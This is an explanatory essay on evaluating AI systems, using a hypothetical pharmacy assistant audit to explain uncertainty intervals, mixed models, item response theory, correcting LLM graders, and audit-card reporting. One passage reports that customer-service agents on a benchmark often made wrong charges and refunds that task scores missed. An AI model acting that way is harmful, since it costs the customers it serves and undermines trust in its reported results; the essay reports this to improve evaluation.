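For the pharmacy, the auditor can use both without waiting for a general theory. The auditor can report that the clinic's rate of unsafe answers would be 3.9 times the shop's, give the number of answers at each grade, and call one version of the assistant better if it leads under every reasonable numbering of the grades. If the lead changes with the numbering, the auditor should tell the chain that it has to decide how many minor mistakes it would accept to avoid one that could kill a customer.

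## Estimating uncertainty and generalising beyond the tested questions

The pharmacy chain's claim depends heavily on the only two unsafe answers the assistant gave to the 500 routine questions. If the auditor had drawn 500 other routine questions, the pharmacists might have found no unsafe answers, which would have lowered the estimate for the shop from 0.68% to 0.30%, or five, which would have raised it to 1.25%.

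### The margin of error on 0.68%

A standard error describes how much an estimate typically varies when someone repeats the sampling. For a rate p based on n independent answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The shop's rate combines a routine rate and a complex rate with weights of 95% and 5%, so the auditor squares the weights and adds:

SE = √(0.95² × (0.004 × 0.996)/500 + 0.05² × (0.06 × 0.94)/500) ≈ 0.27 percentage points

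A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. In this case it runs from 0.14% to 1.22%. If many auditors repeated the exercise, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate. This interval includes rates both below and above 1%, so the audit has neither established nor refuted the chain's claim. For the clinic, the same 1,000 answers give an interval of about 1.7% to 3.5%, which is enough to reject the claim there.

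Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who present the UK AI Security Institute's statistical framework *HiBayES*, make a similar point about the thresholds in developers' safety policies. If the limit is a score of 25% and results are reported as single numbers, 24.9% and 25.1% fall on opposite sides of it, although hardly anyone would call one harmless and the other dangerous. They want decision rules that account for the uncertainty in the scores.

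The rough interval is too optimistic in the pharmacy case because it relies on a bell curve, which fits poorly with so few failures. For the routine questions alone, the same method gives −0.15% to 0.95%. The low end is impossible, and the high end would wrongly reassure the chain that the routine rate is under 1%. The exact interval is about 0.05% to 1.4%. If the true rate were at the upper end, an auditor would find two or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, they would find two or more only 2.5% of the time. Combining the exact intervals for routine and complex questions gives roughly 0.3% to 1.7% for the shop.

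Adding complex questions would hardly narrow the interval, because the routine questions account for 96% of the variance (the squared standard error). The auditor's even split suited the study of complex questions better than an estimate of the overall rate. If the estimate stayed at 0.68%, the auditor would need about 2,800 questions in the same split to bring the top of the rough interval down to 1%, or about 1,900 with five routine questions for each complex one. Even then, if the true rate were 0.68%, the audit would have only about an even chance of getting the top of the interval to 1% or lower, since the new estimate could easily be higher.

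### Two kinds of accuracy

The calculation so far treats the 1,000 questions as a sample from a population. Developers who publish benchmark scores often don't say whether they make this assumption. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

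Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy may have the same best estimate, but their error bars differ. Suppose a system always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other 50 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no uncertainty, but its generalised accuracy has a standard error of 5 points because another 100 questions might include 43 or 58 that it can answer.

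In general, with n questions and K tries at each:

Variance for benchmark accuracy = W/(nK)

Variance for generalised accuracy = B/n + W/(nK)

Here W is the average variance within questions, which comes from a system answering the same question differently on different tries. B is the variance between questions, which comes from some being easier for the system than others. More tries shrink the W term but don't change B/n, so an auditor who asks the same 1,000 questions ten times each can't get the precision that 10,000 different questions would give.

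With one try per question, the variance for generalised accuracy reduces to the usual p(1 − p)/n. This explains why NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, finds that the usual error bar is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST adds that two systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could then truthfully say that its model beat a rival on the test, even though a buyer would have little evidence that it would win on a new set of similar questions.

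The chain is making a claim about customers' questions in general, so it should use the wider error bar. Benchmark accuracy would be the right quantity if the chain had a list of 50 questions that the assistant must never get wrong.

### A mixed model

NIST recommends that evaluators consider generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple one looks like this:

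logit(pᵢⱼ) = μᵢ + uⱼ, where uⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

- pᵢⱼ is the probability that system i answers question j correctly.
- logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, which turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value.
- μᵢ is the level of system i, which statisticians call a fixed effect.
- uⱼ is how much easier question j is than average, or harder if it is negative. Statisticians call this a random effect because the model treats it as a draw from a population of questions.
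- N(0, σ²) is a bell curve centred on zero, and σ describes how widely the questions vary in difficulty.

The model is "mixed" because it contains both kinds of effect. To get generalised accuracy from it, an evaluator has to average the probabilities over the bell curve. If μ is 2 and σ is 2, the system answers a question of average difficulty correctly 88% of the time, but its generalised accuracy is about 78%. Its accuracy on easy questions can't exceed 100%, so they raise the average less than hard questions lower it.

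Evaluators can add further terms when questions come in groups. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compared Gemini versions using a statistical model with a random effect for each of 428 questions and another for each of the nine subtests they belonged to. The pharmacy's auditor could add a random effect for each medicine. If the assistant has the wrong information about one brand of ibuprofen, it may fail all ten questions about that brand, and those ten failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

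NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave nearly the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simpler methods. The simple average had the widest intervals, averaging over repeated tries narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The extra precision depends on further assumptions, such as a bell-curve distribution, though NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check them.

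The estimates of question difficulty may be more useful to an auditor than the narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The pharmacy's auditor should therefore be wary of assuming that questions pharmacists find easy are also easy for the assistant.

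NIST also split the variance for two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, they were less consistent on each question and the questions differed less. Extra tries at each question would therefore make the score more precise on "Formal Fallacies" than they would on "Penguins in a Table". The pharmacy's auditor has only one answer to each question, so no statistical model can separate the two sources of variation there. The auditor could separate them by asking a few hundred of the questions five times each.

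### Very small samples

Luettgau and colleagues also use mixed models, in a Bayesian form that starts from stated assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the data. They say this gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which matters when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, says such models are hard to fit to small samples. They could both be right, because the stability can come from the starting assumptions rather than the data. For the pharmacy's routine questions, assuming at the start that every failure rate is equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.60%, 1.5 times the 0.4% the pharmacists observed. An auditor who uses this approach should show how the result changes under other reasonable assumptions.

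*HiBayES* includes an unsafe rule that treats two systems as equivalent if one's interval lies wholly inside the other's. Suppose one system gets 500 of 1,000 questions right (an interval of about 47% to 53%) and another gets 5 of 10 (about 19% to 81%). The rule would declare them equivalent, although the second might be far better or far worse. To show equivalence, an auditor should decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the interval for the difference between the systems' scores lies within that limit.

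### Item response theory

The mixed model above is close to the simplest model in item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams. The latent trait it infers is usually called ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, gives the simplest version, the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the ability of system i and βⱼ is the difficulty of question j. A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly when the question's difficulty is 0, a 50% chance when it is 1 and a 12% chance when it is 3. Richer versions also include each question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker systems, and a guessing rate for multiple-choice questions.

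The main attraction is that evaluators can compare systems that took different tests. Suppose system A gets 80% on a test whose questions all have a difficulty of −1, and system B gets 60% on one whose questions all have a difficulty of 1. In the Rasch model, ability is the log-odds of success plus the difficulty. A's ability is therefore 1.39 − 1 = 0.39 and B's is 0.41 + 1 = 1.41, so B is more able despite its lower score.

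This works only if someone has already put the difficulties on a common scale, for instance by giving both tests to the same systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines the link between two versions of METR's time-horizon measure, which share only seven systems. On a logarithmic scale, each unit of difference between systems on the old version corresponded to about 1.21 units on the new one, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Reliably detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Links based on only a few shared systems can easily distort trends over time.

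Evaluators also need results for individual questions, which developers often don't publish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore fits an IRT-like model to each benchmark's average score. It acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves nearly doubles its weight, even though the answers haven't changed.

Difficulty estimates can also make tests shorter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* explains that in the Rasch model, a question's information about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the system answers it correctly. This is 0.25 for a question the system gets right half the time and 0.0099 for one it gets right 99% of the time, so the first gives about 25 times as much information as the second. An adaptive test therefore always chooses the most informative question next. The pharmacy's assistant hardly ever fails easy questions, so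 an adaptive test would ask it mostly hard ones. This would be an efficient way to compare two versions of the assistant. But the chain's claim is about the rate among real questions, and the auditor could work out that rate only by estimating how difficult the shop's real questions are.

### When the assumptions fail

The basic model assumes that one ability explains all the answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found three broad dimensions in a set of safety benchmarks, which it calls strictness in refusing, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together they explained 77% of the variation between models. Some benchmarks ranked models in roughly opposite orders, so a single "safety ability" score would have hidden a trade-off.

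IRT also assumes local independence, which means that if we know a system's ability and the questions' difficulties, its answer to one question gives no further information about its answer to another. Questions about the same passage can violate this assumption, as can ten questions about the same brand of ibuprofen.

The systems being tested may be too alike to count as separate test-takers. *OpenGameEval* (2026) fitted an IRT model to the results of 13 AI models that each attempted 84 game-programming tasks 16 times. The 13 came from only four families (Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM), and about 76% of the variation in ability was between families, so they provide much less information about the tasks than 13 unrelated test-takers would. The IRT model also assumed that stronger systems do better on every task. That assumption is usually sensible, but it means the analysis can't identify tasks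 on which weaker systems do better.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much the differences between human exams and AI benchmarks matter for item response theory (IRT). AI benchmarks typically have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and the AI models' abilities may bunch together. Jiang and colleagues took realistic question properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks and simulated answers under three IRT models. They had set the true values, so they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few AI models or their abilities didn't follow a bell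 curve.

That is a reason for caution about more optimistic results. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used a neural network to fit IRT to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, and Jiang and colleagues included an estimator of this type in their tests. The smaller benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues built agreed better with human preferences, which is one good piece of outside evidence for their method. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) offers weaker support. It tests whether IRT recovers the true ranking better than simple averaging, but it uses answers generated from an IRT model. Such a simulation can't show that real models' answers follow IRT.

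AI evaluators have an advantage over psychologists because they can put the same question to twenty fresh copies of a model, whereas a person asked twenty times would remember it. This lets them estimate the probability of success directly and check whether ability and difficulty combine as the formula requires. Stanford AIMS Lab also describes a way to find faulty questions that depends less on the accuracy of the ability scores. Questions that strong models tend to fail and weak ones pass are suspicious, and when researchers flagged such anomalies in nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. The pharmacy's auditor could run several assistants on the test questions and ask a pharmacist to recheck any that show this pattern.

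### When a model does the grading

The calculations so far have treated the pharmacists' grades as correct. Grading 1,000 answers takes the pharmacists 100 hours, so the chain may prefer to have a language model grade a million conversations. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, describes automated grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI.

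Suppose the grader catches 90% of unsafe answers (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of safe ones (its specificity). Of 10,000 answers to shop customers, 68 are unsafe. The grader flags 61 of those and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,932 safe answers. The measured unsafe rate is therefore 1.6%, more than twice the true 0.68%, and most of the flagged answers are safe. Yet the grader agrees with the pharmacists on 98.9% of answers, which would look excellent in a report. Arawjo warns that high agreement does not justify analysing a grader's raw scores, and found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

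If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, they can correct for them. Let r be the true unsafe rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity and f the share of answers that the grader flags. The flagged answers are the unsafe ones it catches plus the safe ones it wrongly flags:

f = s × r + (1 − c)(1 − r)

Collecting the terms in r gives f = r(s + c − 1) + (1 − c), and therefore:

r = (f + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

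For the pharmacy, this is (0.01605 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00605/0.89, or 0.68%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to model graders. People and the grader both label a calibration set of answers, from which the evaluator estimates s and c. The evaluator then widens the interval to reflect the uncertainty in s and c as well as in f.

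When failures are rare, that uncertainty can greatly change the estimated rate. The same flagged share would imply a true rate of 0.12% if the specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, and 1.23% if it were 99.5%. To know the specificity to within half a point, the pharmacists would have to check about 1,500 safe answers, more than the auditor's whole test. The pharmacists' own mistakes matter for the same reason. If they wrongly mark one safe answer in 500 as unsafe, they would produce about one false alarm among the routine questions, where they found only two failures.

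A newer method, prediction-powered inference, uses the grader differently. It starts from the rate that people found in the calibration set and adjusts it by how unusual that set looks to the grader:

estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on the large set − grader's rate on the calibration set)

Suppose the pharmacists find 0.7% of 1,000 randomly chosen answers unsafe, while the grader flags 1.8% of the same answers and 1.6% of a much larger set. The 1,000 answers therefore seem to include a slightly higher share of unsafe ones than the larger set, so the estimate should come down a little. The size of the correction is the 0.2-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ. With λ at 0.38, the estimate becomes 0.7% − 0.38 × 0.2% ≈ 0.62%. The original method sets λ to 1, and a later version uses the value that gives the narrowest interval.

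Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the classical correction. Their formulas give these standard errors for the pharmacy's grader, if pharmacists label 1,000 random shop answers and the grader labels an enormous number more:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
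|---|---|
| Pharmacists' labels alone | 0.26 |
| Classical correction | 0.36 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.32 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 0.21 |

Two of the three ways of using the grader are worse than ignoring it, because its false alarms outnumber the failures it catches. The best method narrows the interval by only about a fifth. Arawjo suggests that a grader is worthwhile when the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is at least 0.4, but here it is about 0.34. The chain would do better to improve the grader's specificity or pay the pharmacists for more hours.

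Lee and colleagues show that the classical correction stays unbiased when the calibration set has a different mix of answers from the one the auditor wants to describe, while existing alternatives may not. But this holds only if the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is truly unsafe. A grader that is accurate on a simple paracetamol question may do badly when a customer takes six medicines, so the auditor should calibrate it separately on routine and complex questions.

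Comparing two systems is riskier still, because a grader's accuracy can differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarises a grader's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and ranges from 0 for a useless grader to 1 for a perfect one. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In these tests, correcting both models' scores with a single calibration could produce a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The pharmacy chain should therefore recalibrate its grader for each version of the assistant it compares. Even a high J isn't enough when failures are rare. The pharmacy's grader has a J of 0.89, yet the unsafe rate it gives is more than twice the true one.

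No correction helps if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents that handle transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found, and it flagged no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. For that batch f is zero, so the formula gives a rate of zero or less, whatever the grader's sensitivity. People therefore have to read a random sample of the answers that the grader cleared as well as those it flagged.

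### Errors that more data can't fix

All these intervals describe the uncertainty from a limited number of questions, tries and human labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* distinguishes generalising to more questions drawn in the same way from the larger step of generalising to the concept being measured and to deployment. A standard error covers only generalisation to more questions of the same kind.

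If the auditor tested 100,000 questions, half of them complex, and forgot to reweight the answers, the interval would run from about 3.1% to 3.3%, which is narrow but far from the shop's rate. A mixed model wouldn't help, because it would generalise to a population in which half the questions are complex.

A wrong concept is harder to notice, because the pharmacists may all apply it consistently. The stricter definition of "unsafe", which adds two routine failures, gives the shop a rate of 1.06% instead of 0.68%. With a million labelled answers, the auditor could estimate each rate to within about 0.02 percentage points, but would still need pharmacists and customers to decide which definition describes the answers that hurt people.

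## Reporting the context of an audit

Suppose the pharmacy chain puts this line on its website: "An independent audit found that 99.3% of our assistant's answers were safe." The figure comes from the auditor's estimate that 0.68% of answers were unsafe. Customers can't find out from the website that the auditor tested only dosing questions, weighted the results for the shop's customers and didn't count refusals as unsafe. They also can't find out that the estimate was too uncertain to settle whether the rate is under 1%, that the chain paid for the audit, or that the developer may have replaced the model since.

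### What goes on an audit card

Staufer and colleagues proposed the audit card to keep such facts with the result. A developer can put the card's information in the report it already publishes with a new model instead of in a separate document. The card's checklist has more than 70 questions under six headings: who, what, how, access, integrity and review.

Under every heading, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions, and admit the limitations of their findings. The pharmacy's auditor would justify making half the test questions complex by explaining that the assistant fails most often on those. One assumption is that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask. If that is false, the 0.68% could be wrong for everyone. One limitation is that all the questions were in English, so the auditor has no estimate for customers who write in Polish.

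The "who" part of the checklist covers the auditors' expertise, their experience with similar systems, any accreditation or training, and whose perspectives they bring. A report can describe those perspectives in anonymous, aggregated form. Without details about the auditors, readers may assume that "expert reviewers" were pharmacists when they were software testers.

The questions about what the auditors evaluated cover the exact version of the system, the parts they left out, the scaffold, the harms they looked for and the people who will use the system. Auditors also have to say whether they measured capability or propensity. These details stop readers from applying a model's exam score to the whole assistant, or from treating the success rate of a red-teaming exercise as the rate in ordinary use.

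To report the "how" of an audit, auditors describe their method, explain why it measures the property they care about, and say what different scores mean. Readers might think "0.68%" is trivial, so the auditor could add that it means 68 unsafe answers for every 10,000 dosing questions. Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to specialist guidance for the details, because a benchmark and a user study need very different descriptions.

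An audit weakened by limited access or resources can still look reassuring. Auditors therefore report whether they could only query the system or also examine its internals, which documents they saw, what the company kept from them, and how much time, money and computing power they had.

Integrity covers how the company chose its auditors, what it paid them, any earlier dealings between them and any limits in the contract. It also covers opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will give it the result it wants. This can mislead readers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the pharmacy chain secretly commissions three audits like the one above and publishes only the lowest figure. If the true rate is 0.68%, the published figure would average about 0.45% by chance alone.

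Finally, auditors say who reviewed their work, how they resolved disagreements, where readers can send corrections, and who gets which parts of the results. If only the chain's legal department reviewed the work, readers shouldn't treat that as an independent check. Under the checklist, auditors also define their terms clearly and include a summary that non-technical readers can follow.

### When a result goes out of date

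Staufer and colleagues also want auditors to state obsolescence criteria, meaning changes to a system or its use after which an evaluation no longer counts as evidence. Examples include substantial further training, new components and a different deployment context. The checklist adds discoveries about similar systems and advances in technology, and includes a question about how long the auditors expect the result to stay relevant if nothing changes.

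Different changes affect different parts of an audit's result, so a single expiry date would be too crude. If complex questions rise from 5% to 8% of the shop's dosing questions, the overall rate of 0.68% is out of date, but the rates for each type of question still hold. Anyone can use them to calculate the new overall rate (0.92 × 0.4% + 0.08 × 6% ≈ 0.85%). If the developer updates the model, the auditor has to measure both rates again.

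The criteria must also describe something people can notice. "Substantial further training" is a poor criterion for the pharmacy chain, which can't see how the developer trains its model. "Any change in the model's version number" is better, as long as the developer changes the number whenever it changes the model.

### Where the template came from

Staufer and colleagues first searched for research on AI auditing, evaluation and reporting, but found only eight relevant papers. They then widened the search to transparency, the technical design of evaluations, and the social setting in which people use AI, which brought the total to 25. They scored each paper on 24 items, such as how the auditors were paid, giving 2 if the item was a central recommendation, 1 if a minor one, and 0 if the paper didn't mention it. Over four rounds, they worked out which items mattered most and were practical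 for auditors, then grouped and prioritised them with advice from experts.

The literature supports some parts of the card better than others. Of the 25 papers, 23 were scored as making assumptions a central concern, though some of these mainly urged evaluators to consider the context of use. Fourteen papers didn't mention integrity. The case for asking about contracts and payment therefore relies less on agreement among AI researchers than on experience in other fields, where companies have strong incentives to influence their auditors.

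The researchers also interviewed 10 people who design, run, write up or use evaluations. Two spoke off the record, so the analysis draws on the other eight. Some said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and earlier work. An evaluation developer at a leading AI company said that writers include so little about the evaluators in reports because they lack time or believe the technical details already show how good the work is. Others said that policymakers read the reports only at a high level, and that the main readers are other evaluators.

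### What evaluation reports left out

To find out how much of this information was already public, Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025. Some came from developers and others from outside evaluators. For each item, they gave a report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The scores rated the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation, so a team that had no review but said so and explained why would get a 2 for review.

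| Item | Reports with any information | Reports with comprehensive information | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 18 | 4 | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | 12 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Limitations | 18 | 8 | 1.30 |
| Who | 12 | 3 | 0.75 |
| What | 20 | 5 | 1.25 |
| How | 20 | 3 | 1.15 |
| Access | 7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Review | 18 | 4 | 1.10 |

The paper gives a mean of 0.56 for assumptions, but the 20 individual scores average 0.60. The overall mean is still 0.86 with this correction. Averaging ordinal scores is a problem, but counting the reports that covered each topic avoids it and shows the same gaps. Every report included some information about what the evaluators tested and how, but only seven included any about access and only three about integrity.

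Those three reports all came from developers, and mostly described contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores. The seven reports from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, METR and government institutes, all scored 0 for integrity. Readers therefore learned least about payment and selection from the outside evaluators' reports, where they might most want to rely on the evaluator's independence.

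None of the 20 reports gave obsolescence criteria. Reporting also varied within Google DeepMind, whose four documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, so the company could evidently write fuller reports than it often did.

The survey describes reporting in early 2025. Some outside evaluators have since disclosed much more about the terms of their work, as METR did for its work at Anthropic and Transluce did for its pilot with OpenAI. These are good examples, but showing that reporting has improved in general would require repeating the survey.

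### Evaluation Cards

Few evaluators may want to answer 70 questions. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that new forms duplicate work people have already done for other reports, and that such forms have rarely caught on. Reuel also co-wrote the audit card paper. *Evaluation Cards* instead uses software to collect published results, match them to descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and show readers what is missing. It covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

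Much of the work is establishing what each score refers to. A model may be listed as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another, so the software has to recognise both names as the same model. It also breaks down vague claims. For example, it interprets "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as listed by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

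The software then adds four signals:

- Reproducibility concerns whether someone else could run the test again. The software looks for a few basic settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the maximum length of its output. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric.
- Completeness is the share of 28 fields about the benchmark that contain information, including its purpose, scoring and known limitations. The median was 10.7%, or three fields.
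- Provenance identifies who reported a score and any known risks of the benchmark. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.
- Comparability flags results that differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than that.

The missing settings matter most for AI agents, whose scores can depend heavily on the harness and the computing budget. Every agent benchmark result lacked information about the evaluation's plan and limits. Developers also documented their results less well than outsiders did. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

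The figures on documentation may understate how well creators document their benchmarks. The software takes many of its descriptions from an existing collection of benchmark cards, but it could match only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a card. The rest have no card in the collection, even if their creators described them well in a paper. Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparability signal ignores sampling error, so it can flag a gap that is only noise.

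The software uses the same record to show researchers a list of the missing settings and to show policymakers and other readers a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It gives no grades or pass marks, which is sensible because a benchmark could have all 28 fields filled in and still measure the wrong thing.

Software can't collect facts that nobody has published. It can label the pharmacy audit as third-party work if the auditor declares it, but the auditor still has to disclose that the chain paid for the audit and refused to hand over its complaints log.

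### NIST's draft and its critics

Governments have also begun to write guidance for evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. The draft is for technical staff who run benchmarks that software can grade, and has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. On reporting, it recommends that evaluators include statistical estimates of uncertainty, share details and data, and make only claims that the evidence supports. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

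NIST took comments on the draft until March 31 and doesn't seem to have issued a final version. Its newer guidance is also still in draft. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, helps organisations build assessments around their own objectives. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22.

The most detailed criticism of AI 800-2 concerns the information that averages leave out. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models in which researchers repeated each task five times. They found that models became much more accurate between early 2024 and late 2025, but only slightly more dependable. The comment recommends that evaluators report how consistently a system behaves, how well it handles rewording and faults, whether it can predict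 when it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are.

The first of these could change what the pharmacy chain does. Suppose two assistants each give unsafe answers to 6% of 500 complex questions. One always fails on the same 30, all about children's syrups, so the chain can send those questions to a pharmacist. The other fails on a different 30 each time, so the chain has no obvious way to single out the dangerous questions. A report that gave only the 6% rate would make the two assistants look identical.

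The Princeton researchers also consider transcripts essential for judging the safety of agents. They used a model to check transcripts from a customer-service benchmark against a set of rules, and found that the most common violation was wrong charges and refunds, which the task-completion scores hadn't revealed. Publishing transcripts of the pharmacy test would let outside pharmacists dispute individual labels.

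In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil rights and civil society organizations led by the National Fair Housing Alliance ask for stricter standards in areas such as housing and healthcare, including separate results for groups that civil rights law protects and monitoring after launch. They also want NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm.

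The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers of different races towards different neighbourhoods. Its staff read the raw data and found fabricated information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. They also found that repeating a test can be difficult because the company behind the grading model may withdraw it. An auditor who uses an AI grader should therefore report its exact version and keep a set of human labels for checking a replacement.

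Some of these requests go well beyond the scope of a guide to automated benchmarks, and NIST could reasonably cover field testing and monitoring elsewhere. But any report on benchmarks should include separate results for different groups. An assistant that answers 99.3% of customers' questions safely could still be dangerous for people who ask in poor English.

### The international network's guidance

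In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network is made up of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* builds on NIST's draft but is aimed specifically at third-party evaluators. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability.

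Its most useful advice for reporting is about keeping records. Evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's work and of any AI grader's, and record the model's version, the settings and the exact version of the test code. They should also name the provider, because a model sold under the same name can have different capabilities at different companies. One company may compress the model to save money, or accept only shorter inputs. If the pharmacy chain moves to a cheaper provider, its assistant could get worse even though the model's name hasn't changed.

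Evaluators often try several prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. The highest score on the questions used for this tuning will probably be too high, and the guidance calls reporting it one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using perhaps 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until the final run. Evaluators should also document what they tried and discarded, so that readers can judge whether the final test was fair.

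The guidance excludes red teaming, propensity tests, studies of human users and the interpretation of results. Most of the pharmacy audit falls outside it because the audit measured a propensity and pharmacists did the grading. The guidance also has no section on who the evaluators are, who pays them or what their contract forbids.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), fills part of this gap. It recommends disclosing an evaluation's purpose and method, the system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. Its advice applies to evaluations in general, and it is the only government document discussed here that explains at length what evaluators should keep secret.

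| Proposal | Evaluations it covers | Main help for someone reading a result |
|---|---|---|
| Audit cards | All kinds | Who the auditors were, what they could see, who paid and when the result expires |
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | Missing settings and conflicting scores |
| NIST's AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | Uncertainty, shared data and careful claims |
| The network's guidance | Existing automated tests, mostly of capability | Exact versions, settings and logs |
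| ISED's post | All kinds | What to publish, and what to withhold from whom |

The documents overlap on test settings and differ most on what to report about the auditors. The network's guidance doesn't require auditors to disclose that they used to work for the developer. An audit card has questions about integrity but leaves details such as the model's temperature to other guidance, so a good report needs to combine the two.

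### The pharmacy's audit card

A short card for the pharmacy might look like this. The details about staff, review and contracts are invented for the example.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Two independent pharmacists judged the answers and a statistician designed the sample. None of them had audited a chatbot before. |
| What | The assistant on the shop's website in March, with its filter on. We measured how often it gives unsafe answers to ordinary dosing questions in English (a propensity). |
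| How | We asked 500 routine and 500 complex questions, once each. The unsafe rates were 0.4% and 6%. Weighted 95 to 5 for the shop, the overall rate is 0.68% (interval about 0.3% to 1.7%). This neither confirms nor refutes the claim of "under 1%". |
| Access and resources | We had a test account, the instructions, the filter rules and three months of conversations. We had no access to the model's weights. The pharmacists spent 100 hours on the answers. |
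| Integrity | The chain chose us and paid a fixed fee. It could correct facts but not change the conclusion. We had not worked for the chain or the developer before. |
| Review | A third pharmacist, whom we paid, checked all 32 unsafe answers and 100 of the others. We have withheld customers' details, the test questions and ways past the filter. |
| Justifications | Half the questions were complex because the assistant fails most often on those. |
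| Assumptions | The test questions resemble real ones, and the three months of conversations are typical of the year. |
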